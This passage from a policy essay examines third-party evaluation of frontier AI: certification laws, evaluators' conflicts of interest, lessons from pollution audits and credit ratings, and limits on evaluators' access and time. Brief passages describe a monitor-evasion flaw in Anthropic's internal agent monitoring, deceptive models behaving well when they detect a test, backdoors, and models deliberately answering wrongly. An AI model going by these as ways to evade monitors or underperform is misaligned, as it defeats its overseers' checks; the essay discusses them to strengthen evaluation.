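The rules could still favour particular firms. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards. This avoids duplication, and accountants know how to check a company's controls. But it also makes the requirements easier to meet for large accounting firms than for a small group of biologists, who may be much better at judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

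The federal draft could have a stronger effect. Before granting a licence, the director of CAISI would have to find that the applicant's plan was adequate for every category of catastrophic risk, from biological weapons to loss of control. SecureBio and Irregular each specialise in only some of these categories. The requirement would favour big general firms, which might have to hire the specialists anyway, unless the regulations let specialists join together or work under another firm's licence.

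The Judiciary Committee also worried about a race to the bottom, because testers compete for clients and the easiest way to please a client is to pass its models. Obernolte and Trahan's main answer is to require CAISI to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the required level of safety. This would give every tester a strong reason to be careful before approving a model.

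The draft would also give testers a reason to keep quiet about mistakes they find later. An IVO that discovered its earlier approval was wrong would have to report the mistake within seven days, and might lose its licence as a result. The draft would work better if it treated a prompt, honest correction differently from a concealed failure. For much the same reason, aviation regulators have long protected pilots who report their own mistakes.

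Licensing also gives officials power over the testers. An IVO would need CAISI's permission to stay in business, whereas private evaluators can now publish without the White House's approval. An administration friendly to a developer could threaten a critical tester's licence, and one hostile to a developer could favour testers that shared its view. The draft provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, which would make blatant favouritism harder, but the director would still decide. CAISI's recent history gives little confidence that the post would be filled or that the director would be independent.

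TechNet, a trade association, told the California legislature that different IVO frameworks in each state could subject developers to conflicting rules without clearly improving safety. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits a company has already had done to meet similar requirements elsewhere. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

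### Protection from lawsuits

The fiercest argument over SB 813 was about what developers should get in return for having their AI certified. Under the March 2025 version, certification by an MRO would have been a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage caused by the AI. It would have protected both the developer and businesses using the AI, unless the misconduct was intentional.

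The Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, however careless either had been. The committee also thought that a business would have less reason to look for dangers in a certified product, because knowing about them could only weaken its defence.

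Supporters could answer that developers have little reason to join a voluntary scheme without a reward, because testing costs money and may reveal something embarrassing. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed the bill argued that it would encourage companies to meet up-to-date requirements while leaving room for innovation. Fathom still lists "legal clarity" among the benefits that should attract companies.

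The legislature weakened the protection in stages. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence against it. Later amendments removed the presumption too. Under the signed law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

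This probably changes little, because courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people and opposed the original bill, had pointed out. A developer with a good audit can show it to the jury, and the family can show that the auditor missed the fault that killed the pedestrian. That is fairer than immunity, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

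The difficulty mostly disappears if testing is compulsory. Lawmakers don't need to reward a company for obeying the law, and Illinois required audits without offering immunity in return. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private people can't sue under the Illinois bill, but that only limits who can enforce the bill's new duties. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. Lawmakers have little reason to offer developers a shield for the catastrophic risks where Fathom itself thinks testing should be compulsory.

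## Whether payment, selection and ownership bias evaluators

Even the federal draft, with its licences, would let developers choose and pay the organisations that check them. Scale AI had closer ties to developers. When it signed its agreement with the US institute in February 2025, it was already selling training data to developers whose models it might have to test, and four months later Meta bought nearly half the company.

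A conflict of interest gives an evaluator a reason to favour one result, while bias is a skew in the results themselves. A referee whose daughter plays for the home team has a conflict of interest even if every decision is right, and proving bias would require reviewing the decisions. AI evaluators have many known conflicts of interest, but hardly anyone has repeated their tests in a way that would reveal bias.

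### Scale's ties to developers

If Scale sold a developer 10,000 worked chemistry problems and later tested that developer's model on chemistry, a poor result would be bad publicity for Scale's own data. A good result might only mean that the problems Scale sold resembled the test. Accounting firms had a similar problem when they sold consulting to companies they audited, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services an auditor could sell to a client.

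Meta's purchase gave Scale a part-owner that trains frontier models. Meta bought 49% of the company in non-voting shares in June 2025, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to work on Meta's models but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale's managers had an obvious reason to please Meta even though it had no votes. Meta had also been a customer since 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

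The institute had chosen Scale before any of this happened. Neither side seems to have said whether they reviewed the agreement afterwards.

Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google planned to cut ties with Scale, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with the company, which it had begun to do before the deal. Both customers were probably worried mostly about secrecy, because an order for training data can reveal what a developer is working on. A developer that no longer trusted Scale with its orders would be unlikely to give it an unreleased model to test, since that would reveal far more. Meta's purchase may therefore have damaged the 2025 testing scheme even if it didn't bias any results.

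Scale tried to reassure its customers. Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Scale would keep each customer's data separate and give Meta no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Wang would have no part in daily operations. The company's conflict rules included recusing directors from decisions in which they had a conflict. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told Bloomberg Law in July that Meta had "no preferential access".

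These are sensible rules for protecting secrets, but a test can be biased even if nothing leaks. An employee who had never seen Google's data could still stop looking for jailbreaks in a Meta model a day early. Lennon and Levinson were writing for customers and didn't discuss testing, so they didn't say who at Scale would approve a report on a Meta model or whether the report would mention Meta's stake.

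People have also moved between Scale, the government and developers:

- Michael Kratsios was Scale's managing director in November 2024, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. President Trump chose him the next month to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Senate confirmed him in March 2025.
- Christina Knight was a senior policy adviser at US AISI before she went to Scale to work on red teaming and safety evaluations, according to Stanford Law School's *Christina Q. Knight*. She had made the move by mid-2025.
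- Summer Yue, who had led Scale's research lab, SEAL, left for Meta in 2025.
- Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was advising both Scale and xAI in November 2024. He told Fortune that he held no shares through these roles and that Scale paid him $12 a year, against $1 from xAI.

There is no evidence that Kratsios arranged Scale's agreement, though his move looks the most awkward because the agreement came between his selection and his confirmation. His office doesn't run NIST, and Scale says the partnership grew out of dealings that began under President Biden. Knight's and Yue's moves also have an innocent explanation, since few people know how to test frontier models and the same few employers want to hire them.

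### The incentive in figures

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator hopes for $2 million of future work from a developer. The chance of being rehired is 90% after a favourable report and 60% after an adverse one, so the expected value of the work is $1.8 million after a favourable report and $1.2 million after an adverse one. The evaluator therefore has an expected $0.6 million to gain by changing an adverse report into a favourable one.

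Suppose that an evaluator caught shading a report would lose $5 million in fines and damaged reputation. Shading still pays if the chance of discovery is 5%, because the expected penalty is only $0.25 million, but not if the chance is 20%, which raises the expected penalty to $1 million. The expected penalty equals the gain from shading when the chance is 12%.

This calculation leaves out conscience, which probably keeps most reports honest, and other clients, some of whom might pay more for an evaluator with a reputation for strictness. It also applies to evaluators that charge nothing. For a nonprofit, the $2 million could be the value of access to the developer's next model, which it needs for its research.

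Developers could end up with lenient evaluators even if no evaluator deliberately softened a report. Suppose there are 200 honest evaluators, 100 whose methods always produce favourable reports and 100 whose methods always produce adverse ones. If developers rehired 90% of the first group and 60% of the second each round, about 73 of the first and 22 of the second would remain after three rounds. A conflict-of-interest form wouldn't detect this selection effect, because the evaluators would have nothing to declare.

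Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new auditing laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). This is about as close to direct testimony as anyone has come, but it is second-hand and anonymous, and an evaluator can be careful about wording without changing a finding.

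### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment and selection distort reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change those terms for some plants and compare the results, which they reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

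The old system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost up to about 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

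The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, and about half were randomly assigned to the new terms. For these plants the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

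Under the old terms, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. The new terms made such false reports about 80% less likely. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They presumably did so because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully about plants that hadn't hired them than about plants that had, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

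The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that each change depended on the others. If nobody checked the readings, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. An auditor picked at random would have little reason to take measurements that the fee didn't cover.

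### Credit ratings and Boeing

Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations in that they also judge what might go wrong. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. This doesn't prove that payment made the ratings bad, because the agencies also had poor models and underestimated how far house prices could fall.

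Comparisons between agencies isolate the effect of payment better. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Duflo and colleagues cite two more studies. One compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The other compared two teams within a single agency, and found that the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. None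 of these studies was a randomised trial, but they all suggest that even experts with a reputation to protect favour whoever pays them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers do some of its checking. Certain Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays them. In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee's investigation (2020) cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

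The survey is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show how many approvals were wrong because of it. There was also no comparison group of government inspectors, and they might have missed the danger too, because Boeing hadn't fully explained the software to the agency. Congress kept delegation, but a December 2020 law requires the agency to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and prohibits managers from interfering with their work.

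No AI developer's staff have comparable authority to approve models for the government, and evaluators embedded at OpenAI still answer to their own organisations. But the aviation regulator delegated partly because it had too few experts, which was also part of Scale's case for private testing.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have the same incentive as the auditors of Gujarati factories, because a developer can drop an evaluator just as a factory could drop an auditor. There are also far fewer developers than factories, so an evaluator that loses one of half a dozen possible clients loses a large part of its market.

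The cheap audits in Gujarat may be the most useful warning. An auditor who skipped the measurements had to invent a number, but an AI evaluator that puts too little effort into eliciting a model's abilities can get a reassuring result without writing anything false. A low fee or a short deadline therefore favours the developer in tests for dangerous abilities, even if the evaluator is scrupulous.

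The direction of the bias depends on the test. A developer usually wants a high score in mathematics and a low one in making nerve agents. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, points out that some of today's evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models. A charity that believes AI could cause a catastrophe, on the other hand, might be more inclined to fund an evaluator whose results are alarming. There is no good evidence on how much this affects findings, but bias against developers is worth considering as well as bias in their favour.

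Bias is harder to measure in AI than it was in Gujarat, where engineers could take another reading at the same chimney. Even honest testers of AI models get different scores. Repeat tests would still catch the worst problems if the second evaluator had the same version of the model, the original prompts and the records of the run. Developers sometimes ask outsiders to repeat the developers' tests, but nobody seems to check a random sample of the outsiders' tests.

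### How evaluators get their money

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines an assessor that has a contract with the company it assesses as a second party, and only an assessor without one as a third party. By these definitions, most outside testing of frontier models isn't third-party testing. The paper acknowledges that the line can blur in practice, and it does here, because an evaluator that takes no fee may still sign a confidentiality agreement to get access.

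| Evaluator | Money | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office | Free use of models; staff with friends at developers |
| Transluce | Includes donations from Anthropic employees (32% of 2025 revenue) and OpenAI employees (6%) | May accept free computing credits |
| Apollo Research | Philanthropic grants and commercial work | Staff working inside OpenAI |
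| SecureBio | Asks some companies to cover its costs | Depends on developers for early access |
| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic in April 2025 | Assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor |
| Scale AI | Sales to developers, governments and others | Meta's 49% stake |

METR goes furthest in refusing money, accepting no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses a large amount of free model access. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from developers for evaluations if it says so, but it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees, owns no shares in developers, and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models.

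Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI provided 38% of Transluce's revenue. That is a large share, but a donation from an employee isn't the same as a fee from the company. The donors may be the people most worried about what their employers are doing. For example, The Decoder reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from AI companies' employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, said these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. But employees often hold shares in their companies, so a damaging report could lose them money.

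An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer can still have personal ties to it. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, which METR examined, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation was over, but readers may still wonder whether he was already in talks about joining while it was under way.

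In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That may be right, but applying those rules strictly in such a small field could exclude many people who know how to do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models.

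Bak-Coleman gives examples of ties that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, doesn't require evaluators to disclose. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. A METR assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed those talks, but truthfully answered "no" to the checklist's question about current employment.

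Besides requiring disclosure, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. They also count ties to competing products. Under a similar rule, an evaluator who was applying for a job at Anthropic could explain how its systems work but would leave the conclusions to colleagues. The rule on competitors would matter for Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and has Anthropic as an investor. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

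METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little refusing money can achieve alone. Anthropic paid METR nothing but still decided how much of the evidence other people could check. It had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and disclose which findings depended on the missing evidence.

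### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them said they hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement.

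Epoch apologised. It said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until o3's launch and that it should have negotiated harder. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap between the scores doesn't prove cheating. Epoch published a much lower score than OpenAI had, which is, if anything, evidence against the idea that OpenAI's money had biased it.

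Keeping the funding secret did the most damage. If Epoch had disclosed it from the start, the mathematicians could have considered it when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have treated OpenAI's announcement as a company's result on a test it had commissioned.

Philanthropy can replace a developer's money, but the evaluator then depends on its donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $70,000 for FrontierMath from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025, soon after the dispute, and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. Coefficient's main backers include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

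Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint about such connections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through their charities, to many of the organisations that evaluate those companies, and asks how people would react if BP and Shell had similar links to the groups checking them. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

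Many outsiders probably would. But a shared donor has much less leverage over a particular report than a client does. Anthropic can decline to invite METR back next month, whereas a donor would have to learn of an unwelcome finding, care about it and be willing to cut a grant over it. Bak-Coleman accepts that his argument is partly about perception. He doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed, and his comparison with oil companies is strongest as a reason to look for one.

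### Matching the remedies to the evidence

In an accord with the White House dated 29 September 2026, developers promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants evaluators to disclose their business ties before they start, and somebody independent to review the quality of their work. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules would probably bring it customers, but the accord does leave these questions open.

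The remedies on offer work on different parts of the invented calculation.

| Remedy | Effect on the evaluator's incentive | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing money and ties | Little, though readers can discount the result | FrontierMath, where late disclosure cost trust |
| Accreditation or rotation alone | Little, unless somebody checks the work | Gujarat's old system, which had both and failed |
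| Banning ownership and other business | Reduces how much the evaluator could lose | Ratings differed more when more business was at stake |
| Assigning evaluators and pooling fees | Narrows the gap between the 90% and 60% chances of more work | Gujarat's new system, as part of a package |
| Repeating a random share of tests | Raises the chance of discovery | The same package in Gujarat |

Disclosure is easy and worth having, but it doesn't remove an evaluator's hope of more work. Accreditation doesn't stop a competent evaluator from being lenient. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists and concluded that it was "not a silver bullet". California's new register of auditors has some of the same weakness as Gujarat's old rules, because the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

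The AI Evaluator Forum says that an organisation with evaluators inside a frontier developer shouldn't do other significant business with such developers, be owned by one, or accept pay that depends on its findings. Scale would fail the first condition. It could still write tests with the government and publish them for others to run, which is much of what it has done so far. But the case for letting it grade its own customers' unreleased models is weak.

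Pooling the money is harder to arrange. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that developers would pay into but not run. It cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially operated independently. Evaluators would have to meet basic requirements, such as experience in red teaming and good security. The plan also says that money alone isn't enough and mentions the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the work. Unless the fund also decided who tests which model, developers could keep choosing lenient evaluators.

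The Federation of American Scientists combines more of these ideas in its proposal for a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, which would also help new auditors enter the market. The clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign the auditor for each audit. If OpenAI needed a test of biological risks, for example, it would pay its fee and accept whichever qualified group the clearinghouse assigned.

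This is close to what worked in Gujarat, with some important differences. The researchers there raised the money for the audits, so the trial provides little evidence about a fund that the audited companies pay into. The plants also couldn't return to choosing their own auditors if they disliked the results. Repeat tests, which were central to the trial, aren't among the proposal's four main recommendations, though the clearinghouse could presumably order them as part of its oversight.

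The clearinghouse might have only two or three candidates for some tests, because an evaluator that studies scheming can't replace one that studies viruses. A developer would soon know all of them. New entrants would help, which is a good reason to subsidise them. The clearinghouse would also need to set fees high enough to pay for thorough elicitation. Otherwise, even a fully independent evaluator could produce a superficial assessment.

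The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure, and the government also has conflicts of interest because it buys from the developers. Drawing auditors at random from each speciality and publishing the draw would help, because officials would find it much harder to send a friendly auditor to a favoured company.

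The opt-in fee is the biggest weakness. A developer could join the clearinghouse, get a bad report and leave the next year, regaining the choice of auditor that assignment is supposed to remove. Congress could fix this by making membership compulsory for the largest developers, or by requiring developers that leave to accept assigned auditors for several more years.

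## Whether evaluators have enough access, time and staff

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still miss a dangerous ability if the developer gives it only the finished product and a few days to test it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few had access before release or more access than users did.

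### What each kind of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three grades. Black-box access lets an evaluator question the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and the right to train it further. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change everything, including the signals that pass through the model as it runs.

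Someone with an ordinary account has the most basic kind of black-box access. They can find the mistakes and jailbreaks that customers might find. But if the model won't plan an attack on a company's network, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards helps to settle whether a model fails at a task because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards stop it. Suppose a model breaks into 2 of 50 practice networks with its safeguards on and 30 with them off. The public version would look almost harmless, but anyone who found a reliable jailbreak would have something much closer to the version without safeguards.

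Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can spot a misleadingly low score, for example when the model works out the right answer to a chemistry question and then gives a wrong one.

All of this still counts as black-box access, and querying a model is a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 200 attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts, so a cap on queries can determine whether the evaluator sees the behaviour at all.

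Grey-box access makes this easier because an evaluator may get the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely it was to produce each word. The evaluator can use them to estimate the chance of a particular answer without sampling responses until it appears.

Evaluators who are allowed to train a model further can test whether an ability is missing or only hidden. If a model does badly at virology but does well after training on a small set of ordinary biology answers, it probably had most of the knowledge already, and someone else could bring it out the same way. This test matters most for open-weight models and models that customers may retrain.

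White-box access lets an evaluator look inside the model for signs of dishonesty or for a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. A tester who could only ask the model questions would have to guess the phrase. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release.

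Evaluators can also learn a lot from the developer's documents and staff. A list of what went into the training data may suggest which dangerous subjects the model has studied. The full records of the developer's tests may show that it ran them only with the safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues mention a lighter alternative from 2025, when OpenAI attested to METR that OpenAI's own results were not contradicted by METR's findings. An attestation is quick and reveals no confidential information, but METR's readers had to trust that OpenAI had made the comparison fairly.

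Evaluators can find some problems only from inside the company. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. Changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look like something else, and the monitors would then be much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and questioning the finished model would not have revealed it.

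One kind of access is a poor substitute for another. An evaluator might read every document about the training data and still miss a backdoor. Inspecting every signal inside the model would not show whether anyone reads the monitors' warnings.

### How much confidence an assessment can support

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels cover the audited company as well as its models.

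| Level | Time | What the auditors get | What they can detect | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, sometimes months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; visible reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; anything the developer hides |
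| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; detailed safety records; interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | The most sophisticated deception |
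| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, reliably enough to verify a treaty | In principle, no deception that matters |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. A reader who mistook the first statement for the second would trust the company far more than the auditors intended.

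Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible during 2027 if people started investing heavily.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or campaign for audits, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and AVERI, so they have an interest in a scale whose upper levels require much more auditing. But the scale limits what evaluators can claim for their existing work, which is a point in its favour.

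### Days instead of weeks

Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, close to the 30 calendar days that Executive Order 14409 allows the US government. Evaluators have often had much less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both periods are short even for AAL-1.

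With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail. If a tester discovers on the fourth day that a faulty tool made the model fail half its hacking tasks, a 20-day evaluation leaves time to fix the tool and start again, but a five-day one may force the tester to publish a low score with a warning not to trust it.

Conditions have improved for some evaluators, who have had more time and been able to read the model's reasoning. But in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reported that researchers often share a single connection to a model, with a limit on how fast they can use it.

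If five evaluators shared an allowance of 3,000 queries a day, each would get 600. Each would then need five days to make the 3,000 attempts required to check properly for a single behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames these conditions on testing being voluntary. He told Axios that because companies don't have to share their unreleased models, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator in that position may accept five days of testing because it would otherwise get none.

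### What serious testing costs

As models improve, evaluators need harder tests, which use more computing power and sometimes require expensive purchases. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

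A test with 20 zero-days would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million to prepare, or 10% to 20% of the American centre's annual budget. It might not stay useful for long, since a responsible tester would want the software's makers to fix the flaws. One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper for the tester but worse for the software's owners.

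Skilled staff are also expensive and scarce. AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is more than the American centre gets in a year. UK AISI is the exception among public testers, with over 100 technical staff.

Developers release models quickly. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in April 2026 and had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by 12 June. An evaluation of 20 business days would fit between those releases, but an AAL-2 audit takes months and might end after the next model came out. Its findings about the model would then be out of date, though its findings about the company could still be useful.

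As a rough estimate, if six developers each released four major models a year, and each model needed 20 business days of testing, evaluators would have 480 days of work a year on each subject. Two full-time teams per subject could just about handle that if the releases were evenly spaced, but they won't be, because developers race each other. A team that specialises in viruses also can't help with testing for cyberattacks.

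Working inside companies takes even more people. Apollo's six staff at OpenAI will spend the equivalent of two working years on one developer. Charnock and colleagues warn in their paper on embedding that evaluators may have to take people away from pre-deployment testing and research to do this work, but hope that growing demand will eventually bring more evaluators into the field.

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or 40 times the American centre's budget. That could pay for a lot of training and equipment,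 but half of it would come from a developer whose models need testing, and new evaluators will take time to learn the job.

### Promises of access inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, which commits them to much less.

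By 15 October Anthropic had started giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The engagements at OpenAI have been narrower, and more is known about their terms. METR's earlier visit to Anthropic is included for comparison.

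| Engagement | Staff and time | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | Most internal activity was outside its scope |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A small team, six days on site | Records of what the agents did in the Hugging Face break-in | No queries to the model involved |
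| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A few models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | No publishing of results on internal-only models |

METR also plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will choose its own priorities within that run, which is valuable, although OpenAI chose the run itself.

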